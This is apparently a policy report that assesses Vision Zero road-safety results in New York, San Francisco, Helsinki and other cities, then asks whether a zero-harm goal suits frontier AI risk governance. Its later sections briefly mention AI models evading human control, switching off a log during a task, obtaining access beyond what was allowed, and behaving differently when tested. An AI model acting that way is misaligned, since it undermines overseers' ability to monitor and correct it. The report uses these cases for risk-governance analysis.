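Bill de Blasio took up Vision Zero in August 2013, while running for mayor of New York. He proposed to end the city's traffic deaths within ten years, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Bill de Blasio Outlines His "Vision Zero" Plan* (2013). He announced the policy on 15 January 2014, two weeks after taking office, with the same deadline, as Katinas (2014) reported in *Mayor puts his 'Vision Zero' plan in motion*.

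In its *Vision Zero Action Plan* (2014), New York City promised safety improvements to 50 intersections and corridors, 250 speed bumps, speed cameras at 20 new sites and much more police enforcement. Late that year, it lowered its general speed limit from 30 to 25 miles per hour (48 to 40 km/h).

| Year | Road deaths in New York |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 701 |
| 2000 | 381 |
| 2011 | 249 |
| 2013 | 299 |
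| 2014 | 259 |
| 2015–2016 | about 231 a year |
| 2017 | 222 |
| 2018 | 206 |
| 2019 | 220 |
| 2020 | 243 |
| 2021 | 273 |
| 2022 | 255 |
| 2023 | about 260 |
| 2024 | 253 |
| 2025 | 210 |

The first three counts come from the action plan, the 2017 count from City of New York (2018), and the 2018–2020 counts from amNY. The counts for 2014 and 2022 come from The Sanders Firm, a law firm. The figure for 2015 and 2016 is the 1,885 deaths that BK Reader's *Last Year Was the Deadliest Under Vision Zero* (2022) reports for 2014 to 2021, minus the counts for the other years in that period.

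Most of the decline came before Vision Zero. Yearly deaths fell by 402 (3.6% a year) between 1990 and 2013, and by 89 (2.9% a year) between 2013 and 2025.

New York City officials usually measure progress from 2013, which was an unusually bad year. Streetsblog NYC's *NYC Pedestrian and Cyclist Traffic Injuries Hit Five-Year High in 2013* (2014) warned that some of the improvement in 2014 might be "reversion to the mean". Deaths in 2025 were 30% lower than in 2013, but only 24% lower than the 2008–2012 average and 16% lower than in 2011.

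New York still did much better than the rest of the country. Fung (2023), using health department data, put the city's death rate at 3.4 per 100,000 people in 2013 and 2.3 in 2018, a fall of about a third. The national rate rose by 9% over the same years.

From 2001 to 2011, deaths among people in cars and trucks fell from 146 to 52, which accounted for most of New York City's progress, according to Streetsblog NYC's *A Closer Look at 2014's Traffic Death Statistics* (2015). Pedestrians benefited more after 2014. About 152 died each year from 2008 to 2012, judging by NYC DOT's *Bicycle-Pedestrian and Motor Vehicle-Pedestrian Crashes*, compared with 112 in 2025.

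Much of the early gain disappeared after 2018. Deaths rose by a third in three years, and 253 people died in 2024, the deadline year. In *Traffic Deaths Reach All-time Low* (2026), the city's transport department, NYC DOT, announced 205 deaths for 2025, one fewer than in 2018 and the lowest since records began in 1910. By September 2026 the count for 2025 had risen to 210, according to Kuntzman's *Mayor Mamdani Offers Bold 'Vision Zero Reimagined' But Details Are Few* (2026). That would make 2018 the year with the fewest deaths, although a difference of four is too small to be meaningful.

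The drop from 253 to 210 is more impressive, because chance alone would produce one that large only about 2% of the time. But it followed a slowdown in construction. According to the city's performance report, the city built 224 speed humps and cushions in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, down from 433 the year before. It also built 17% fewer miles of protected lanes.

### San Francisco's missed date

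San Francisco adopted Vision Zero a month after New York and also pledged to end road deaths by 2024, according to CTPS, the Boston region's transport planning staff. *SFMTA Report Shows Higher Number of Severe Crashes* (Rudick, 2026) reports 100 fatal or severe crashes in the city in the first six months of 2026, against 96 a year earlier and 92 in 2014. Rudick gives the rise since 2025 as 8%, but the 2025 and 2026 counts differ by only 4%.

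If all three numbers cover half a year, as they appear to, they show no visible progress after twelve years of Vision Zero. They are not evidence that the streets became more dangerous, because two periods with the same underlying risk would differ by eight or more crashes more than half the time. Federal data on deaths suggest the same. San Francisco had 165 deaths from 2008 to 2012 and 174 from 2018 to 2022, though deaths per head fell by 3%.

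San Francisco installed speed cameras, which greatly reduced speeding, but at only 33 locations. It cancelled protected bike lanes on Market Street and a plan to remove a traffic lane from Franklin Street, and it decided against a citywide ban on right turns at red lights. It also cut back the safety project in West Portal, where a driver had killed an entire family. Rudick, who writes for a publication that campaigns for safer streets, blames concern about traffic and lost parking. The city's transport agency points to larger vehicles and to stand-up scooters and similar devices, whose injury crashes rose by 32% in 2025.

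### Helsinki, Oslo and small numbers

Helsinki, a city of almost 690,000 people, had no road deaths from early July 2024 to July 2025. The city had been lowering speed limits since 2021, according to ROADPOL's *Helsinki Achieves Zero Road Deaths in 12 Months*, and more than half of its streets now have a limit of 30 km/h. It also has 60 fixed speed cameras, mostly on faster roads. Roni Utriainen, a traffic engineer for the city, said lower limits were a key measure but not sufficient alone (Heinz, 2025, *How Helsinki cut traffic deaths to zero with smart planning*). Injuries had fallen from nearly 1,000 a year in the 1980s to 277, according to Sanchez's *How this city went an entire year without a single traffic death*.

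Oslo had one road death in 2019, a driver, after it had removed hundreds of parking spaces from its centre and lowered speed limits. Heinz counts that year as one without deaths. In Heinz's comparison of cities for 2024, Oslo had 0.56 deaths per 100,000 people, or about four deaths in total.

Swings of this size are normal. Fatal crashes in a city are rare and mostly unconnected, so the chance of a year without any depends only on the number the city should expect:

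probability of no deaths = e^(−expected deaths)

If traffic deaths follow a Poisson distribution, a city that averages three a year will have none in about 5% of years and five or more in about 18%. The number can therefore go from zero to five without any change to the streets. For the same reason, Streetsblog USA's *Are American Cities Making Progress on Traffic Safety?* (2018) plotted three-year averages instead of single years.

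Helsinki's twelve months without a road death ran from July to July, a period nobody had picked in advance. Over ten years, a city that averages three road deaths a year has a 40% chance of at least one calendar year without any. If the twelve months can start on any date, the chance rises to about 80%.

Helsinki's twelve months without a traffic death are weak evidence that its streets improved in 2024, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Helsinki* reports that officials called the situation exceptional. But they do strongly suggest that the city was already very safe. At New York's 2025 rate of about 2.4 deaths per 100,000 people, Helsinki would average 16 deaths a year, and a year with none would almost never happen by chance.

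A long run without deaths is harder to explain by luck than a short one. *Five Lessons for the 10-Year Anniversary of Vision Zero* (2024), a review by the New York campaign group Transportation Alternatives, reports that Hoboken, a city of about 60,000 people across the river from Manhattan, had gone seven years without a traffic death by early 2024. At New York's rate, Hoboken would have had about ten deaths on average over seven years, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 25,000.

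Hoboken's leaders credit its years without a traffic death to "daylighting", removing the parking spaces nearest each corner so that drivers and pedestrians can see each other. Hoboken is also small and dense, with few fast roads, so it would probably have had few deaths anyway, and its record doesn't show how much daylighting contributed.

### Studies with comparison groups

The best study of New York, Dragan's *Major Traffic Safety Reform and Road Traffic Injuries*, uses injuries, which are common enough to measure well. It analyses claims from 2009 to 2021 under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and compares the change in the city with the change in nearby counties, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if injuries fell by 20 per 100,000 people in the counties and by 90 in the city, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 70 per 100,000.

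The estimated reduction was 77.5 injuries per 100,000 people a year (95% confidence interval: 57.6 to 97.4), or about 25%. Hospital admissions fell by about 20% and brain injuries by about 30%. APHA, the association that publishes the journal version, reports savings of $90.8 million in the first five years. The effect disappeared during the pandemic.

The comparison cannot account for other changes that affected the city more than its suburbs, such as the arrival of the Citi Bike sharing scheme and ride-hailing companies like Uber at around the same time. It also measures the combined effect of cameras, redesigned streets, lower speeds and policing, so it does not show which of them worked.

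Studies of many cities are less encouraging. Ferenchak's *U.S. Vision Zero Cities* (2023) examined 18 early adopters from 2007 to 2019 and found a statistically significant fall in total deaths in only two. The lack of a significant fall in the other 16 is not strong evidence that the policy failed there. A city with San Francisco's 165 deaths in five years would have to cut them by about a fifth before a standard test could distinguish the fall from chance, so the test would usually miss a real improvement of 10% or 15%.

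Pooling the cities makes smaller effects easier to see. Between 2008–2012 and 2018–2022, the death rate rose by 15% in 17 large cities that had adopted Vision Zero by 2016 and by 40% in the other 83 of America's 100 largest cities. Only three of the 17 reduced their rate:

| City or group | Deaths per 100,000 people, 2008–2012 | Deaths per 100,000 people, 2018–2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 3.37 | 2.58 | −24% |
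| Boston | 3.47 | 3.14 | −9% |
| San Francisco | 4.10 | 3.98 | −3% |
| All 17 early adopters | 5.07 | 5.85 | +15% |
| The 16 without New York | 5.90 | 7.44 | +26% |
| The other 83 cities | 8.35 | 11.71 | +40% |

New York has almost a third of the 17 cities' population, and without it their advantage shrinks by nearly half. The adopters also started out denser and richer, both of which are associated with fewer deaths. After adjustment for these differences, the death rate rose by 2.0 per 100,000 in the adopting cities and 3.2 in the others. A gap that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time, so Vision Zero may have slowed the rise in deaths, but the evidence is not firm.

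### The pledge and the streets

The evidence is better for particular street measures than for the pledge. Dragan cites a comparison of New York streets that found 35% fewer crashes on those that got the lower speed limit in 2014 than on exempt streets. NYC DOT reports 14% fewer injuries and deaths where it had recently installed speed cameras than at similar places without them. On corridors the city rebuilt, pedestrian crashes fell immediately by about 6% compared with similar corridors it had not rebuilt.

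The city has also reprogrammed traffic lights at nearly 6,000 intersections so pedestrians can start crossing five to seven seconds before cars may turn. Each change costs about $1,200. Transportation Alternatives found that pedestrian deaths and serious injuries fell by 34% at these intersections, but some of that fall would have happened anyway if the city chose places with recent crashes.

Cities can take all of these measures without setting a goal of zero deaths. New York was rebuilding streets before 2014, and its action plan reported that deaths had fallen by 34% at places with major engineering changes since 2005, twice the improvement elsewhere. Henderson, Nevada, did not make an early pledge to reach zero, but its death rate fell by 41% between the two five-year periods, to slightly below New York's.

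A pledge could still help if it brings money and staff. In 2025, interviewers spoke to road safety officials in seven large American cities with low death rates and seven with high ones. Most of the safer cities had political support for safety, and one had gone from two transport planners in 2008 to about 25. In one of the cities with high death rates, an official said, "It felt like lip service when we adopted Vision Zero". But the safer cities already had narrower streets and denser neighbourhoods, and they may have adopted the pledge and hired more planners because their voters wanted both.

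Streetsblog USA's *Where Cities Are Investing, Vision Zero Is Working* (2025) argues that too many places adopt a plan and do not follow through. San Francisco's cancelled projects fit this description. But supporters of this argument have to judge each city by what it built, not by whether deaths fell, or they will repeat the error in Neucom's count of building contractors.

### Policing and who gets the tickets

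New York's 2014 plan relied more on the police than Swedish policy did. It presented law enforcement before street design and attributed 70% of pedestrian deaths at least partly to dangerous choices by drivers. Vision Zero's founders would have asked why the street's design allowed those choices to be fatal.

Critics including Lee, Conner and Lugo objected that the police action fell heavily on delivery cyclists and minority districts. Later figures support them. According to Transportation Alternatives, Black and Latino New Yorkers, about half the population, received 92% of jaywalking summonses and 84% of summonses for cycling on the pavement in 2022. They were also involved in 89% of the traffic stops in which police used force. Streetsblog NYC was still reporting a police "ticketing blitz" against cyclists in January 2026.

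Transportation Alternatives says that most of the new plazas, bike lanes and traffic calming went to wealthy, white neighbourhoods. Between 2014 and 2020, traffic deaths fell by 20% among white New Yorkers but rose by 7% among Latino and 23% among Black New Yorkers. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, also found that lower-income residential neighbourhoods had received few safety improvements relative to their risk, although it thought the city's plans targeted them appropriately.

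In Dragan's study, by contrast, injuries among Black Medicaid enrollees fell by 30% to 50% relative to the nearby counties, more than among enrollees overall. Both findings can be true, because one concerns deaths and the other mostly nonfatal injuries. The comparison of deaths also ends in 2020, when the pandemic had already reversed some of the gains.

That reversal has become an argument for policing. Streetsblog NYC's *NYPD Enforcement, Now in Decline, Was Once a Key to Vision Zero* (2024) reports that traffic enforcement collapsed during the pandemic and that the loss of safety hit low-income people of colour hardest. Dragan rightly calls the drop in ticketing only a potential cause, because emptier streets in 2020 also gave drivers more room to speed.

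The objection is strongest against tickets for jaywalking, which punish the pedestrians a car might kill. It is weaker against speed enforcement, especially by cameras, which cannot use force on anyone. New York has cameras near schools across the city, and the fine is $50. Transportation Alternatives found no correlation between the number of tickets and a neighbourhood's racial makeup or poverty level.

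### Promising zero by a date

New York and San Francisco added a deadline to Sweden's goal, promising zero deaths by 2024, which made their failure obvious. The promise was never realistic. New York cut deaths by about 7% a year between 2013 and 2018, its best stretch under the policy. If it had kept up that pace, about 130 people would still have died there in 2024.

Streetsblog NYC's *Vision Zero: Where Do We Go From Here?* (2014) complained that New York's action plan contained no measurable targets, whereas the previous mayor had aimed to halve deaths by 2030. It suggested benchmarks such as the share of drivers who exceed the speed limit by ten miles per hour. With interim targets, New Yorkers could have seen by 2019 or 2020 that progress had stopped, and officials could have missed one target without failing entirely.

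As the Vision Zero deadline arrived, New York City's Department of Transportation announced "major progress", with traffic deaths 12% lower in 2023 than in 2013 and pedestrian deaths 45% lower. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, issued a new Street Safety Initiative around the time he allowed cars to return to Market Street.

Campaigners in New York could still use the missed promise to criticize the next mayor, Zohran Mamdani. *Blood on the streets* (Kim, 2026) reports that they planned a "die-in" outside City Hall in August 2026 after four people died in hit-and-run crashes within a week. At least 18 cyclists had died that year, compared with 10 in the same period of 2025. But NYC DOT had reported in July that the first half of 2026 was the fifth safest on record.

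On 15 September, Mamdani published a new plan, City of New York's *Vision Zero Reimagined* (2026). It calls itself a "reset" and again aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries within ten years. If annual deaths fell from 210 by 7% a year, the previous best pace, about 90 people would still die in 2036.

Its first goal is to remove dangerous drivers from the streets, so the city still focuses on individual behaviour. One tool is closer to Swedish thinking, as a new state law lets the city order speed-limiting devices in the worst offenders' cars. An official told Kuntzman that this programme was probably more than a year away. Many of the boldest proposals also need state approval, as Nessen (2026) points out in *Mamdani calls for crackdown on NYC's worst drivers*. The mayor could not explain why police had almost stopped ticketing drivers, according to Rivlin-Nadler (2026) in *Mamdani's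 Vision Zero Revamp*.

The plan commits the city to redesigning every untreated priority corridor (the streets with the worst safety records) within three years, and to daylighting at least 1,000 intersections a year by using solid objects to keep cars from parking near the corners. The city can keep both promises because, unlike the number of deaths, they do not depend on luck, and anyone will be able to count the completed projects by 2029.

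## Whether an aspirational zero fits frontier AI

Vision Zero lets traffic continue while people work towards zero deaths. When New York missed its deadline for ending traffic deaths, the city could publish a new plan and try for another ten years. With frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, there may not always be a second chance. Researchers worry that such models could help terrorists acquire a biological weapon or criminals attack a power grid, and that future models might evade human control. Allowing AI use to continue while working towards zero harm is sensible for some risks but probably reckless for others.

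Nobody seems to have developed a proposal to apply Vision Zero or the Safe System to frontier AI. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) instead proposes using AI for road safety, by simulating rare crashes to help road authorities prevent them. The closest work draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in whole organisations as well as in broken parts. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws seven lessons for AI from the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, and *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) uses the same work to criticise how AI safety researchers usually understand safety. But system safety is an approach to design and doesn't settle whether zero is the right aim. The analysis that follows is therefore this report's own, based on separate work on road safety and AI.

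### How developers decide what risk is acceptable

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants set numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator regards a plant as unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and as broadly acceptable if the chance is below one in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasted these limits with those of AI companies, which did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

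AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. These describe what a model can do, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. For example, one of OpenAI's April 2025 thresholds covers a model that can automate whole cyberattacks against "reasonably hardened targets". It includes no estimate of how many attacks would follow and no limit on how much damage is acceptable.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that the companies' thresholds are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no threshold for cyberattacks. METR, which evaluates AI models, had earlier compared twelve published safety policies and found that nine contained capability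 thresholds and eight contained conditions for halting development.

Companies have good reason to rely on capabilities, because a tester can check whether a model completes a simulated attack, but nobody can reliably estimate how many people that ability will harm. A company that had to stay below a numerical limit on harm would also have an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies define limits on risk, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then base their decisions mainly on those thresholds.

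*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that a capability threshold mainly captures whether harm is possible. How likely harm is also depends on circumstances outside the model, such as the number of attackers. Many companies also judge a model by how much risk it adds compared with their previous model or a competitor's. If each of ten successive models adds 10% to the risk of the one before, no single increase looks alarming, but the tenth model carries 2.6 times the original risk.

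Ziosi and colleagues also found no agreed way to combine separate risks into a judgement of overall risk. A company could release a model that narrowly passed on biology, cyberattacks and loss of control without anyone having worked out the total risk. Companies also often leave out safety margins, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for them. The code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reported in September that there was still no consensus on what the state of the art is.

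MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, is harsher in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, its review of five companies' frameworks. The paper argues that a framework should estimate the total risk to society and halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits, and that nearly all of them fail to do this. This test weighs risks against benefits, so even MIRI is not asking for zero risk in that passage.

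Companies have written most of the thresholds for frontier AI themselves, and few of those thresholds contain a number. An aspirational zero would therefore not replace a working system of numerical limits, whereas it might in aviation.

### Counting harm when disasters are rare

Zero works as a goal for road safety partly because officials can count deaths and track progress. Some AI harms are also common enough to count. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists crime, false information and failures of critical systems as areas where AI has already done considerable harm.

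The count is much rougher than the count of road deaths, though. A police officer can see that a car killed someone, but a victim of fraud may never learn whether AI wrote the message. Anterola and colleagues deal with this by estimating the harm with and without AI, using the formula:

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

In an invented example, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success causes a million dollars of harm, so the expected harm is 200 million dollars a year. If AI raises attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3%, the harm rises to 450 million, and AI accounts for 250 million of it.

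Real figures are far less certain. One estimate puts annual cybercrime damage worldwide at about 500 billion dollars, with a 90% range from 100 billion to a trillion. The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of only 16.6 billion dollars. If AI increased the worldwide damage by a fifth, the increase would be much smaller than the uncertainty in the total. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too limited to support any number.

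Better statistics could solve much of this problem for frequent harms, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened. If its probability stays the same every year, the chance of a quiet period is:

chance of no catastrophe in n years = (1 − yearly chance)ⁿ

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of ten quiet years | Chance of at least one catastrophe in thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 3% |
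| 1% | 90% | 26% |
| 10% | 35% | 96% |

If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1%, ten years would pass without one about 90% of the time, and a government might well conclude that its policy was working. Yet the chance of a catastrophe within thirty years would be about 26%. Ten years without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence about the true risk. An official who began by thinking that yearly risks of 0.1% and 1% were equally likely should still give the higher figure a 48% chance after those ten years. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1% with 95% confidence from the record alone would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

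The psychologist James Reason made the same point about organisations in *In Search of Safety*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*. Chance plays a large part in accidents, so a company with weak defences can avoid one for years, while a company with strong defences can still have one. Once accidents become very rare, as in aviation and nuclear power, two companies with equally good records may differ greatly in how close they are to disaster. Reason thought a long period without accidents should make managers more wary, because people forget to be afraid and move money from protection to production.

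Small accidents help to predict large ones only if both have the same causes. Most big house fires start as small ones, so a campaign against small fires also prevents big ones. But managers who prevent falls from scaffolding and injuries from hand tools at a nuclear plant protect their workers and learn very little about the chance of a meltdown. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig had reportedly gone six years without an injury or incident before it exploded in April 2010 and killed eleven workers.

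A falling number of AI incidents could mislead in the same way. If a company halves the number of times its chatbot gives bad medical advice, patients benefit, but the drop is almost no evidence about whether the next model could help someone make a virus. Other small failures may be more informative. For example, a model that switches off a log during a routine task has weakened the same kind of oversight that people would need in a serious loss of control. Investigators would have to show that small failures and catastrophes have overlapping causes before using the number of small failures to measure catastrophic risk.

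### Whether people can recover from a failure

Every road death is a disaster for a family, but a country can study the crash, rebuild the road and try to prevent the next one. Temporary compromises are therefore bearable under Vision Zero. If a road authority waits five years to install a median barrier, several people may die as a result, but the country can still correct the mistake.

Much of what American law calls catastrophic AI risk is of this recoverable kind. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, cover risks that contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Road crashes would almost never qualify, because they kill people a few at a time. A cyberattack that did two billion dollars in damage would qualify, but people could repair the computers and fix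 the vulnerability the attackers used. The road model still fits harms like these fairly well, though each failure people learn from does much more harm.

An aspirational zero fits frontier AI poorly if a single event could kill most of humanity or leave people permanently unable to control AI. Nobody could use what they learned from such an event to prevent another.

Expected deaths do not capture this difference well. After a bad year on the roads, survivors can improve safety and later generations will follow, but neither is possible if everyone dies. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, less than half the number who died on the European Union's roads in 2025. An analyst who looked only at expected deaths would rank the roads as the bigger problem.

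*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for frontier AI, observes that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe makes the severity appear infinite in an ordinary risk assessment. Infinity multiplied by one in a billion is the same as infinity multiplied by one in ten, so the calculation no longer distinguishes a remote danger from an urgent one. The paper treats this as a reason to assess each case rigorously.

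There is still an argument for accepting a temporary compromise with frontier AI, because stopping can also have victims. If new models would help researchers find a treatment a few years sooner, a ban on them would leave some patients to die waiting for it. A government that closed every road would face a similar objection. However, the harm from delay would end when the treatment arrived, unlike the harm from an irreversible catastrophe. A catastrophe would also endanger billions of people who had no say in the developer's decision and no way to avoid the risk.

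The World Internet Conference similarly recommends different responses to different kinds of harm. For harms that are frequent and spread quickly, it recommends prompt response and containment. Where the consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, it wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to take over, roll back or shut down the system.

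### Whether proven countermeasures exist

Vision Zero's engineers can point to large falls in deaths at roundabouts and on roads with median barriers. No frontier AI safeguard has a comparable record against catastrophe. There are no relevant historical data on loss of control, so nobody can compare the number of such disasters before and after a company installed a safeguard.

Sweden adopted Vision Zero without waiting for complete proof, before it had opened its first 2+1 road. A government could similarly adopt a goal of zero AI catastrophes to encourage people to invent and test the safeguards needed to reach it.

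There is also good reason to expect layers of protection to work, because an attacker usually has to complete several steps. Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance of a successful attack by multiplying the chances of completing each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. With four steps at 50% each, about 6% of attacks succeed. If a safeguard reduces the chance at one step to 5%, only about 0.6% succeed, even though the other three steps are no harder. But if AI instead raises the chance at one step from 50% to 90%, the success rate nearly doubles, to about 11%.

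But the comparison with road engineering has two serious weaknesses. First, attackers study an AI model's safeguards to find ways around them, while drivers don't try to defeat a median barrier. Second, AI companies keep releasing more capable models, so a safeguard that held against last year's may fail against the next. By contrast, a barrier that protected people in 1997 still protects them, because the human body tolerates the same forces as it did then.

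Jackson and colleagues also contrast frontier AI with nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail. The American nuclear regulator's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, for example, broke a possible disaster down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. A general-purpose AI model works in open-ended settings, so any list of its possible failures is likely to be incomplete.

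Even simple precautions lack good measurements of their effect. A company can offer a model only to trusted customers, offer it to the public through its own servers, or publish its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Restricting access probably reduces misuse, but Anterola and colleagues had to use their own illustrative guesses for how much, which they described as one of the weakest parts of their evidence.

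### Who the designers are and what binds them

Frontier AI has the advantage of involving fewer organizations than road traffic. The term "system designers" covers nearly everyone involved with roads, while 16 companies signed the safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Koessler and colleagues argue that much of the risk could come from a small number of decisions by such companies, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. A regulator could monitor those decisions much more easily than Sweden's entire road network.

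However, the group grows once a model is in use. Other firms adapt it, connect it to their own tools and sell the result. Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list who depends on whom, so it can be unclear which company is responsible. If a developer publishes the weights, others can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copies back.

Outsiders may also be unable to check what a developer has done. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI companies disclose too little about their safety measures and tests, which makes it hard to verify their claims or establish liability. Outsiders can't see that a company skipped a test the way they can see that a road has no barrier.

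Competition creates another difficulty. A Swedish region that builds a barrier makes its road safer whatever other regions do, but an AI company that delays a dangerous model may achieve little if a rival releases a similar one the next month. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", in a passage that Anterola and colleagues quote. Voluntary pledges therefore protect less well against an AI catastrophe than against crashes at a dangerous junction.

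Sweden never passed a law making all its system designers responsible for safety. American states have begun to impose legal duties on AI developers, without setting zero as a goal. The news site The Paypers describes the laws of California and New York in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois audit requirement in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

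| Law | In force from | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, and a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

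A Swedish road authority could ignore the Road Traffic Inspectorate, but New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation of its reporting duty. That is still a small fine for these companies, since the law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a first fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

The laws are firmer than Vision Zero about who must publish and report, but they do not set an acceptable level of risk. The Californian and New York laws define which harms are catastrophic but not how likely one may be, and developers write their own frameworks. An auditor in Illinois could find that a company had followed its framework even if the framework allowed too much risk. Under Vision Zero, by contrast, Sweden's parliament set the level of safety to aim for but did not give most designers an enforceable duty to work towards it.

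A goal of zero could help here. If the law stated that no AI catastrophe is acceptable, a developer would have to explain each remaining risk as a shortfall and could not treat meeting its own threshold as enough. Legislators would still have to decide who reviews these explanations and what happens when one is poor. Sweden left both questions largely unsettled, which is one reason its regional planners could give safety such low priority.

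### Approaching zero in steps

Road safety improves step by step, and even a half-finished network of median barriers saves lives. AI developers can sometimes deploy safety improvements much faster. New car safety systems spread slowly because people keep their old cars, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for all its customers at once.

Zero is a harder goal for frontier AI because the risk may not fall between steps towards it. Swedish traffic may grow each year, but cars don't become dangerous in new ways. An AI company may halve the risk from one model and then release another that is dangerous in a new way, so progress towards zero has to outpace the growth in what the models can do.

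Slow progress is also more dangerous when a single failure is irreversible. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe started at 1% a year and fell by 3.4% a year, as Swedish road deaths have on average since 1997. The chance of a catastrophe within thirty years would be about 17%, compared with 26% if the yearly risk stayed at 1%. Even if the decline continued forever, the total chance would be about 25%. If the yearly risk instead halved every year, the total would be about 2%. A rate of improvement that is respectable for road safety would therefore be far too slow for AI.

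The 1% in this example is an assumption, and nobody knows the true figure. If it were one in a million, the risk over thirty years would be only 0.003% even with no improvement.

### What could serve as interim targets

A target such as "half as many AI catastrophes by 2035" would be useless, because there have been none so far. Targets would work better for frequent incidents that cause real harm, such as fraud or failures in hospitals. A government could aim to halve verified losses of a particular kind within five years, if it first established a reliable count. But companies facing such a target would have a reason not to report incidents, as building workers do when they are offered a bonus for zero injuries.

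For rare disasters, near misses are more informative. Reason called them "free lessons" because they show how several small weaknesses could combine into a disaster and which defences held. For example, a model might obtain access it should not have, and a monitoring system might stop it before it does any damage.

A government should set targets for the share of developers that report near misses to a common body, and for how soon they repair the weaknesses those near misses reveal. It should not aim to reduce the number of reported near misses, at least at first, because a rise may mean only that people have started to report them. There is much to do, since fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

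Targets for tested safeguards come closest to Sweden's targets for median barriers and speed. A government might require that, by a certain year, independent testers have tried to defeat the safeguards on every frontier model before anyone, including the developer's staff, uses the model. It could also set a target for the share of data centres where operators have shown in a drill that they can shut down a model within minutes. Like New York's promised street corridors, these targets depend on work that people can do and inspectors can check.

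Tests can also provide some of the evidence that a quiet record cannot. It would take about 300 quiet years to rule out a yearly risk of 1%, but testers could attempt 300 attacks on a safeguard in a day. If all the attacks failed, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of attacks of that kind succeed. This result would be useful but limited, because real attackers may use methods that the testers did not think of. Even if only 0.5% of real attacks work, attackers can expect five successes in a thousand attempts. A model might also behave differently when it detects a test.

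Reason preferred targets of this kind to targets for accidents. He thought zero accidents was unattainable and that organisations should seek the greatest resistance to danger they can achieve while staying in business. His objection applies more to promising zero by a fixed date than to working towards zero, and regular checks on defences fit well with Vision Zero. But staying in business is a weak standard for a company whose mistakes could harm everyone, because it permits the company to accept a serious risk of catastrophe if it can't survive otherwise.

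### An aim, a limit or a ban

Governments could use zero for frontier AI as an aim alone, as an aim with a numerical limit, or as a pass-fail rule.

The best argument for using zero only as an aim is that it does not depend on an estimate nobody can make. Zero is also a fixed baseline, so a company that compares each model with it has to account for all the remaining risk, including increases it could miss by comparing each model with the previous one. This aim suits frequent harms, such as fraud and bad medical advice, where people can count failures and learn from them.

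Aiming for zero does not by itself give enough protection against an irreversible catastrophe. A developer could release a model, record the missing safeguard as future work, and then release the next model. On Sweden's roads, similar delays led to deaths that better planning might have prevented, but the authorities could still change course afterwards.

Combining the aim of zero with a numerical limit, as radiation protection does, would cap the risk allowed under the temporary compromise. If a regulator allowed at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year from all frontier AI together, the risk over thirty years would be at most about 0.3%. The limit would rule out the worst projects, and developers would still be expected to reduce the risk below 1 in 10,000 because the aim is zero. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set such limits, as regulators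 already do in aviation.

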